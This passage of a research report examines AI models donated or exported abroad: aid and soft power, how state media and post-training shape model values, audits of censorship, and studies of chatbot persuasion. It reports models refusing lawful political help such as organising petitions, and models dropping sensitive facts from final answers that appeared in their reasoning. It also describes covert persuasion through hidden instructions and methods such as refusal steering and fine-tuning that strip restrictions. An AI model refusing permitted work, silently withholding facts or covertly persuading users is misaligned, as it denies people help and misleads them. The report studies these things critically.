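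Recent American aid cuts may soon provide a better test. Jupp and Korde cite early estimates that American commitments fell from about 86 billion dollars in the 2024 financial year to 19.4 billion in 2025. Washington cut aid to friends and critics alike, largely for domestic reasons, so researchers can check whether votes and opinions changed most where aid fell most. They would still have to account for the fact that officials chose which programmes to save.

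### Rosatom's information centres

Rosatom spends money on winning public goodwill as well as on building reactors. By 2026 it had 27 information centres on nuclear energy in Russia and partner countries, including Bangladesh, Turkey, Egypt and Vietnam, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Russian Reactors Abroad Are a Tool of Soft Power* (2026). The centres offer interactive exhibits, science competitions and virtual tours of power stations. Rosatom also pays for foreign students to study nuclear engineering in Russia, and graduates often go on to work on its projects in their home countries. Its agreements in several countries include a commitment to "form a positive public attitude" towards nuclear power.

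The foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party and opposes nuclear power, sees this as a way to build political influence and narrow public debate. It describes the programmes in detail but does not measure whether they changed anyone's mind. Rosatom's agreements mention attitudes to nuclear power, and people can want a power station without wanting to be closer to Russia. In October 2024, Kazakhstan's voters approved a first nuclear station, by 71 per cent in the official count, before their government had chosen Rosatom to build it.

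Scholarships may matter more than exhibitions. Jupp and Korde's interviewees rated educational exchanges among the most effective long-term tools of American influence, since many foreign officials had once studied in the United States. But exchange programmes pick people who are already interested in the host country, much as donors choose countries that are already friendly, so the participants' later goodwill may not come from the exchange.

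### What to expect from an AI gift

Most AI gifts so far resemble the kinds of aid that did not change votes. A ministry that receives Claude credits can spend them only with Anthropic or on its models, much as a recipient of tied aid has to buy from the donor's companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see an advantage in giving people technology instead of money, because aid money comes with conditions and distortions. But giving technology probably also makes the gift politically weaker, because officials cannot move model credits into the general budget, and budget money seems to be the kind of aid that wins votes.

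The sums are also small. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed an average of 50 million dollars a year across all the countries and programmes in their partnership. American aid to Jordan in 2024 was 36 times as much. Gifts as small as the partnership's should have no detectable effect on any government's UN votes or foreign policy.

Full-stack exports could do more, because they can come with public loans and guarantees. Jupp and Korde's interviewees said budget support and government loan guarantees were among the kinds of American help that recipients value most. They also said that American aid to Jordan, particularly budget support, had given US officials unusual access across its government. If a subsidised data centre buys influence, that influence will probably consist of meetings and specific favours and last about as long as the financing.

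The Pakistani result looks like an upper limit for the effect on public opinion. People who clearly benefit from a donated AI system and know where it came from might rate the giver a few points higher for some years, but an unpopular war or tariff could easily outweigh that. Most people will not know the source. A patient whose nurse consults a donated assistant may never see its name, and someone who uses AI Singapore's SEA-LION has little reason to think about Alibaba.

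A branded chatbot is different because its users see the supplier's name every time they open it. People also use chatbots far more often than they visit a donated hospital, and they can ask a chatbot about the supplier's country. If the answers change their opinions, they do so by persuasion, and the record of foreign aid offers little guide to that.

Opinion polls have not yet isolated the effect of AI models on goodwill toward the countries that supply them. In spring 2025, a few months after DeepSeek became famous, the Pew Research Center found that views of China had improved and views of the United States had worsened in many of the 25 countries it surveyed. But the United States had just raised tariffs and cut aid, which probably mattered much more. A useful survey would question the same people before and after they started using a Chinese or American model, and compare them with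 similar people who did not.

Reverse leverage is likely to be common in AI. Washington and Beijing both want other countries to adopt their systems, so a large country that either could win over can ask both for better terms. Some of Jupp and Korde's interviewees said that aid and high-level diplomacy had sometimes persuaded governments not to buy Huawei's equipment. Others said that ambassadors rarely succeed by telling a country to choose sides, and that governments with urgent needs take whatever help they can get. Tunisia once asked the United States for computers and technical training for its intelligence service. Washington had a fund for countering Chinese influence but deliberated for nine months, and China had already built the facility where the computers were to go. If an AI supplier took that long, newer models would already have overtaken the one it was offering.

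## Whose values the models carry

A donated AI model can spread its maker's values only if its answers differ from the ones its users would get elsewhere. Some clearly do. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. To correct an answer like this, a recipient needs to know whether it comes from gaps in the training text, a deliberate rule or a mistake.

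### How values get into a model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The model picks up the views that are common in that text, far more of which is in English than in any other language. Governments can add to the training text through the media they control. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for material from Chinese state media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 per cent.

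They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese about China's leaders and politics. The change carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Commercial models may have absorbed the same material. Nine raters compared these models' Chinese and English answers blind and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of pairs.

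This first stage produces a base model, which can only continue a piece of text. In the next stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model to answer questions, using example answers and ratings from people or from another model that applies written rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Such rules determine, for example, whether a model gives its own opinion on abortion or sets out both sides.

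Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find out which stage of training makes a model favour one country over another. They took seven small open-weight models from different companies and compared each base model with its finished chat version. They gave each model disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down the other's military plane, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also asked which side had acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries, to cancel out any tendency to pick the first answer.

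Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training, and afterwards took China's side at odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved all three Western models (from Mistral, Meta and Google) against China, and three of the four Chinese models towards it. If each model were equally likely to move either way, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that at least six of the seven moved in the direction their makers' nationality suggests. The size of the shifts makes luck less likely, but Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China. The others ended up near neutral or leaning against China.

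Forced-choice tests can also be misleading. In English, Mistral's chat model put only 9 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the test measured its preference between two answers it was unlikely to give.

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training, whereas Waight and colleagues show how it can enter through the training text. But Bladon and Bent measured which sides models take in disputes between countries, while Waight and colleagues measured attitudes to Chinese leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a base model may have leanings that a forced choice does not bring out. Both stages probably matter. A recipient can often afford to redo some of the post-training but almost never the original training.

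The law also shapes what a model will say. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and many of them to pass a security assessment before they open to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the Central European research institute CEIAS. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, but a company that trains one model for customers at home and abroad also exports the restrictions.

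The United States has no comparable law, but an executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be kept out. Companies that want government contracts therefore have a reason to satisfy the administration's idea of neutrality.

Finally, whoever runs a model can give it standing instructions, which it receives before every conversation, and add filters that block particular questions or answers. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Pan and Xu found that some questions to Baidu's Ernie Bot trigger a suggestion to change the subject, after which the earlier conversation disappears.

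### Testing models against national surveys

The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people in dozens of countries for decades. Researchers often reduce the answers to two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with physical and economic security to what they call self-expression, which includes tolerance, equality and political participation.

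Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer ten of these questions, and placed the estimates on the same two scales as the real results. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults" and no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's true position. The average country is 0.40 units from the world's centre, so answering with the world average would have been more accurate. The models' default answers therefore lean away from that average. Earlier studies that Daryani and colleagues cite found that models mostly resemble people in the United States, other English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

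Naming the country removed most of the error.

| Model | Average distance from the country's latest survey result | Average lag behind the latest survey (years) | Share of the real change captured, in ten countries that moved steadily (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58 |
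| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68 |

Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Qwen, the only Asian model in the test, was the least accurate overall.

The models' errors don't divide clearly into American and Chinese values. Three of the four models rated countries higher on self-expression than their people did, and Qwen exaggerated the most. On the traditional-secular scale, the three American models made countries look slightly too traditional and Qwen made them look slightly too secular.

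The lag is less certain than it looks. Daryani and colleagues matched each answer to the past survey it fit best, so errors could add years to the lag but never subtract them. Claude's answers were about one survey round behind on average, slightly less than if the rounds had been picked at random. Better evidence that the models have outdated pictures of countries comes from six, including India and Zimbabwe, where values had reversed direction. The models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 attempts, even though the question named the year.

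This test shows what a model can say about a country when asked to estimate public opinion. An assistant advising a nurse isn't asked for that estimate, and it may give the advice its makers would consider sensible even if it could say a lot about local attitudes. The survey is also an imperfect measure. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that the survey's scales may not measure the same thing outside rich democracies, and uses the European Social Survey instead.

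### How models describe public figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) avoided questionnaires because most people never give them to chatbots, and models' answers can change with the wording or the order of the options. They asked 19 models to tell them about each of 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as the model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each figure with causes such as human rights, nationalisation or the European Union, to see which causes were common among the figures each model rated highly.

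The widest difference was between what the researchers call progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism. Questions in English, French and Spanish moved models towards the progressive end, and questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian moved them towards the nationalist end. The maker's region had a similar effect. Western models were especially favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and comparatively critical of those associated with nationalisation, protectionism or Russia.

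The gap was widest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were much more favorable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Each model graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the grading, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. But the study shows how a value can reach a user who only asked for a biography. It also applies the same standard to every maker's models, and the American models' values were as recognisable as any others.

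### Refusals, omissions and slant

Models also differ in how often they refuse to answer political questions. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, mostly versions from 2023. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10 per cent for ChatGLM to 60 per cent for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. The American models' rates ranged from 0 to 2.8 per cent. Asking in English lowered refusal rates, but by much less than the gap between the Chinese and American models. That gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain it.

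ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu point out that it was also developed at a university, and that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. The restrictions sometimes block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

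Newer tests separate a model's general caution from its caution about one country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement about a policy. They changed only the cities and the name of the government, so the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country.

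| Models | Refusals when set in China (per cent) | In a foreign democracy (per cent) | In an invented country (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about the same petition in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. American models were also more cautious about China than about other places, perhaps because organising there can be dangerous.

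For most recipients, the last two columns matter more than the first. People who want help with a campaign in their own country can expect it from an American model, but a Chinese model might refuse about a quarter of the time. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 42 per cent of requests that only criticised it. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in censorship on Chinese social media, where officials tolerate a good deal of complaint but suppress posts that could bring people together.

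Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence of an overall difference between Chinese and American models. In a separate comparison, they asked the models for help with political acts such as rigging elections or suppressing opponents, which American models often refuse as well, and with harmful acts unrelated to politics. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the Chinese and American labels among the eight models in all 70 possible ways, 17 gave a difference at least as large.

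Counting refusals misses other ways the models avoid or slant political answers. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the Chinese models' answers to the political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few refusals from DeepSeek, but the model's final answers often left out sensitive material that appeared in its written reasoning. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), refusals by Alibaba's Qwen fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while a score for how closely its answers followed the Communist Party's account rose to the maximum. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because an AI judge gave the score, and AI judges in the same study reported two to three times as much political evasion as human readers did.

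#### Holding American models to the same test

Frank also built a fairer comparison than most by pairing each question that embarrasses Beijing with a Western counterpart. Frank matched questions about the Tiananmen killings with ones about Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and questions about Xinjiang with ones about the internment of Japanese Americans. In a trial of 46 models, a few Chinese models treated the two kinds of question differently, but none of the leading Western ones did. An earlier trial with eight questions of each kind had seemed to show differences nearly everywhere, but these disappeared with 32 of each.

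*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring about Western models. The researchers asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models, in six languages, about political figures. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to the provider's home audience. Omissions are harder to judge than refusals, because any short description leaves something out.

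The American government's own tests are more one-sided. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. iHLS, a security news site, says the test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the evaluation as showing why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But NIST didn't count misleading American narratives, so the evaluation shows that DeepSeek follows Beijing's line more than its rivals do, not which models mislead people more in general.

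The institute's next evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), is more useful to recipients because it tested more languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. A school using it in Peru or Jordan would therefore see the model endorse these points much less often than a Chinese-speaking user would.

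Chinese models can still give Beijing's position when asked about other countries' politics. Sarah Cook, writing for CEPA, describes two European studies that found content controls in DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi on topics well beyond China's domestic politics. She also reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on Estonia's security and concluded that the model "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". An intelligence service has its own view of what counts as propaganda, but independent researchers can repeat the test.

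Together, the tests find that American and Chinese models both favour some values and people over others. Chinese models also withhold or invent facts about a particular set of subjects, and a user has little chance of noticing this.

### What a recipient can change

Instructions are the easiest remedy. Naming the country brought all four models that Daryani and colleagues tested much closer to local opinion, and a ministry can name its country in an assistant's standing instructions. Switching to the local language is less reliable because it doesn't consistently reduce the tilt towards Western opinion, and on questions about China it can make an answer more partisan.

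Recipients with the weights can change a model much further. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a version it had fine-tuned on factual answers about some 300 subjects that Beijing censors. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes this approach and a second one, which removes the parameters most closely tied to censorship. Both kinds of modified model answered political questions more freely and kept most of their other abilities.

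A developer can also adjust a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that this cut an open Qwen model's refusal rate on sensitive questions about China from 92 to 24 per cent. The rate for two much smaller versions fell from more than 80 per cent to about a third.

These figures count refusals, so they share the weakness of the audits. A model that stops refusing may start repeating the official account, as the newer versions of Qwen seem to have done. When Frank edited four models to remove their political caution, three gave accurate answers, but the fourth often named the wrong historical event. A recipient would need people who know the facts to check the new answers.

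The effect of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is less clear. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The company compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions and found that the censorship had not carried over.

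*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests that found R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. Different base models may explain the difference. DeepSeek built most of its own distilled models on Qwen, which already had restrictions, so the censorship need not have come from R1. CTGT also designed its model for financial work, and its training examples may have contained little political content. CTGT sells customised models to companies that worry about inherited censorship, and it tested only one pair of models.

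One comparison suggests that training a model in a local language can change its values as well as its vocabulary. Silma is an Arabic model that a Saudi company built on Google's Gemma. Buyl and colleagues placed Google's Gemini near the progressive end of their scale and Silma at the conservative end, with Jais, a model from the United Arab Emirates. Gemma and Gemini are related but not identical, and some of the gap probably comes from questioning Silma in Arabic. Even so, being built on a Google model clearly did not make Silma share Google's outlook.

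There is much less evidence for other regions. AI Singapore built its latest SEA-LION models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Nigeria's government backs N-ATLaS, which adapts Llama to Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. The developers' first concern is whether a model understands the language at all, and their published tests mostly measure that. Someone could ask SEA-LION and the Qwen model it was built on the same questions about the South China Sea, in Vietnamese, Filipino and English, and count how many of Qwen's answers SEA-LION still gives. This would take a few days, and several governments in the region must want to know the result.

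How much of this a recipient can do depends on the form of the gift.

| Change | With hosted access | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions about the country and its customs | Yes, within the supplier's rules | Yes |
| Fine-tune on local answers | Only if the supplier offers it | Yes |
| Escape the supplier's filters and standing instructions | No | Yes, because they stay on the supplier's servers |
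| Keep a version that has passed local tests | Until the supplier retires it | Yes |
| Find out whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter | Hardly ever | Usually |

The open-weight Chinese models have more serious political restrictions than the leading American models, but recipients can correct them more thoroughly. Few recipients will do so, because most have no reason to look for the problem. A clinic that downloads Qwen to translate leaflets has no reason to test it on Taiwan, so staff who ask about Taiwan will get the default answers.

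### Who should do the adjusting

Any model that serves the whole world needs a default answer to questions on which societies disagree. In the earlier health ministry example, a donated assistant coached nurses to tell the patient about a serious diagnosis first, where local custom was to tell the family first. Neither custom is a mistake, and societies can differ in the same way on more abstract values. *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 AI experts from 10 countries, who described privacy as belonging to a community as well as a person, and fairness as a matter of who gets access and representation.

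A model with one fixed idea of privacy imposes it on everyone who uses it. Making a model neutral may be impossible, and Buyl and colleagues cite the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who prefers open competition between viewpoints to claims of neutrality. If neutrality is impossible, suppliers should let each country adjust the models it uses, so that a few companies in California and Hangzhou don't choose the models' values for it.

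The objection to adjusting a model for a country is that a ministry usually does the adjusting. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries and found that, where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language. Training a model on more local text in such a country would also make it more favourable to the government. A government could also have its national assistant refuse to help anyone organise a petition, even one that supports the government, a pattern that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese models.

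Surveys don't solve this. Daryani and colleagues found that missing answers in the World Values Survey were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions, in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. A supplier that tuned its model to public opinion would have the least information about the countries where governments and citizens are most likely to disagree. Survey averages also give little information about minorities and may be some years out of date.

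One compromise is to let governments adjust how an assistant handles customs but not facts. A ministry could tell an assistant to involve the family in a diagnosis, but not to deny that a massacre took place. Suppliers of hosted models could enforce this, though they would then be deciding what counts as a fact for other countries. Nobody can enforce it on downloaded weights, which governments can already alter. Publishing an assistant's standing instructions would help in both cases, because journalists and opposition parties could see what a ministry had asked for.

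Letting individual users adjust an assistant's values avoids part of the problem. In several countries that receive health aid, gay sex is a crime and most people disapprove of it. An assistant that followed the law or the national average might withhold HIV prevention advice from some of the patients who need it most. If patients could set the assistant's values themselves, they could get the advice, as long as the ministry couldn't read their conversations.

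## Whether using a model changes its users' values

People can use a model without adopting its values. Nurses, for example, may read a donated assistant's advice on who should hear a diagnosis first and carry on as before. Users might adopt a model's values because it argues for a position, because it suggests words as they write, because of what its answers mention and leave out, or because their own writing helps train the next version. Most experiments on these influences lasted minutes, but one followed its participants for about three months.

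### Arguing with a chatbot

The largest test of direct persuasion took place in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 adults to rate how strongly they agreed with political statements on a 100-point scale. Some then spent about nine minutes discussing a statement with one of 19 models instructed to win them over to a particular side, while a control group had no such conversation. Across 707 issues, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change remained.

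The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while knowing the user's background and starting opinion added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Researchers made an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama as persuasive as a much larger commercial model by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9. A government could do the same to a donated open-weight model without the supplier's help, then use it to persuade its own citizens of the government's values rather than the supplier's.

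Experiments on elections have produced similar results. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more, though the effect was smaller in the United States. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The Star's *Studies* (2025) notes that participants came from online gig-work platforms and knew they were talking to an AI.

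In all these experiments, the researchers chose a side and instructed the model to argue for it. An AI assistant for nurses would not normally have such an instruction, so we can infer little from the figures about a donated assistant unless its supplier adds one.

### The same persuasion in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against its users' political views can change those views. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks, until it was familiar. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular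 government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in an imagined vote on paying everyone 1,500 dollars a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
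| Typical number of words about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The one-point change in the imagined vote could easily be due to chance.

Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to attempt it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across any mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it comes up easily, while abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent.

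Brief mentions also had little effect on the people who did see them. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Any effect seems to have faded quickly. It was about three times the overall figure among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, and less than twice the overall figure among those who had one in the week before it.

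Users also rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages.

This is the best evidence so far on what a hidden bias would do in a general-purpose chatbot, but weaker evidence about a school tutor. Users chose the subject, so there were few openings for the bias to appear, whereas a history tutor has to deal with contested events in lesson after lesson. Velez and colleagues also gave the models only mild instructions and did not retrain them for persuasion. Such retraining had made Hackenburg and colleagues' small models much more effective.

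### Suggestions while people write

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one answer. They were more likely to argue for that answer in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

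Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to other subjects, including the death penalty and votes for people convicted of serious crimes, in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, one experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand, and the control group's opinions did not change. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift among people who saw biased suggestions at about half a point on a five-point scale, roughly the same as the shift from Velez and colleagues' open argument. Most people did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference. Scientific American reports that even people who used none of the suggested text shifted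 towards its position.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had suggested those ideas, and the writers had no chance to weigh the ones it left out.

All these assistants were deliberately slanted. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) instead tested GPT-4o with no instruction to favour either of the two countries studied. In the experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received suggestions from GPT-4o. Its first suggestion to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

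The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A simple program could guess the writer's country 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent of the time with them. For the email, where writers had no reason to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, so the suggestions changed more than which foods or festivals people wrote about. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' natural style more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians'. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while essays with suggestions tended towards sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

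These similarity scores are less certain than they look, because they come from comparing the same few dozen writers with one another thousands of times. People can also change their phrasing without changing their values. Agarwal and colleagues gave everyone a short survey of values after the writing tasks, but they used it to confirm that Indians and Americans differed. They could have compared the answers of Indians who had received suggestions with those of Indians who had not, which would have tested directly whether the suggestions influenced values. But with 36 people in one group and 24 in the other, they could have detected only a large difference.

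The same convergence may be under way in academic writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages in the English of research abstracts have weakened since language models came into use. The traces weakened further when a model rewrote the abstracts. Researchers probably use AI more selectively, so the rewriting test gives an upper limit on the effect.

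### What an answer mentions

People ask chatbots what happened more often than they ask for arguments, and the choice of facts in an answer can also influence them. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of history summaries that AI wrote in response to neutral questions. The summaries were accurate but still slightly shifted readers' social and political opinions.

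Search engines now put similar summaries above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) had 2,004 people view mock search pages on four disputed topics, with AI summaries that stressed different sides. The summaries affected people's attitudes, more so at the top of the page than in the middle. Placement made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

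A gift could spread values this way without anyone intending it, because a model can be selective about the information it presents without being instructed to persuade. The omissions that auditors have found in Chinese models could have the same effect on people who ask about recent Chinese history.

What people would have read instead also matters, however. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, the UK AI Security Institute found that talking to an AI about political issues improved people's knowledge as much as searching the internet themselves. A student whose main alternative is a state newspaper might be better informed by a foreign chatbot, even a slanted one.

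An assistant may also treat its users differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the users differed only in their stated politics. Claude refused most users, but it engaged more with conservatives without agreeing with them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. A single figure for a country could therefore hide shifts in users' values in different directions.

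### When users help to train the next model

Developers train new models partly on data from people's use of earlier ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief has crowded out its rivals, not to refer to the cost of changing supplier.

Suppose a farmer tells a chatbot that a pesticide is harmless. The developer trains the next version on her remark and many like it, so the new version's answers express more confidence in the claim. The farmer takes this as independent confirmation, although it is partly based on her own opinion, and she repeats the claim more firmly.

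In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, *N* − 1 people consult one AI while also collecting evidence. The AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is no more than 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is higher, the people and the AI reinforce each other's views faster than evidence accumulates, and everyone settles on something false. For example, if 100 people consult the AI, the group reaches the truth when both weights are 0.08, which makes the product 0.64, but settles on something false when both are 0.12, which makes it 1.44.

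Even a model with millions of users may not pass this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each view as the group grows, so a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an online debate forum. In each round, these agents consulted another copy, which they believed to be an expert but which knew only what they had told it. On all four topics, the agents' opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. The agents had no other source of information, and the researchers had set how much the agents trusted the expert, so the simulation shows only that such a loop could work.

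Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that real users had over a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of ideas in messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the weaker GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

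Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred. An update changes much more than a model's training data. People can also discuss fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

There is better evidence that people absorb a model's bias, which is one part of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. This may not carry over to values, though, because judging faces is very different from judging right and wrong.

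If the loop operates, it would amplify the views of the people whose text trains the model, and they may not share the supplier's views. Users in a small country would contribute very little of that text, so the loop would probably pull them towards opinions common among users elsewhere. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models how people's writing styles converge, identifies two choices that affect the outcome: whether everyone shares one model, and whether the model learns from its users' writing. A ministry that runs and fine-tunes its own copy can make both choices itself.

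### Field studies outside rich countries

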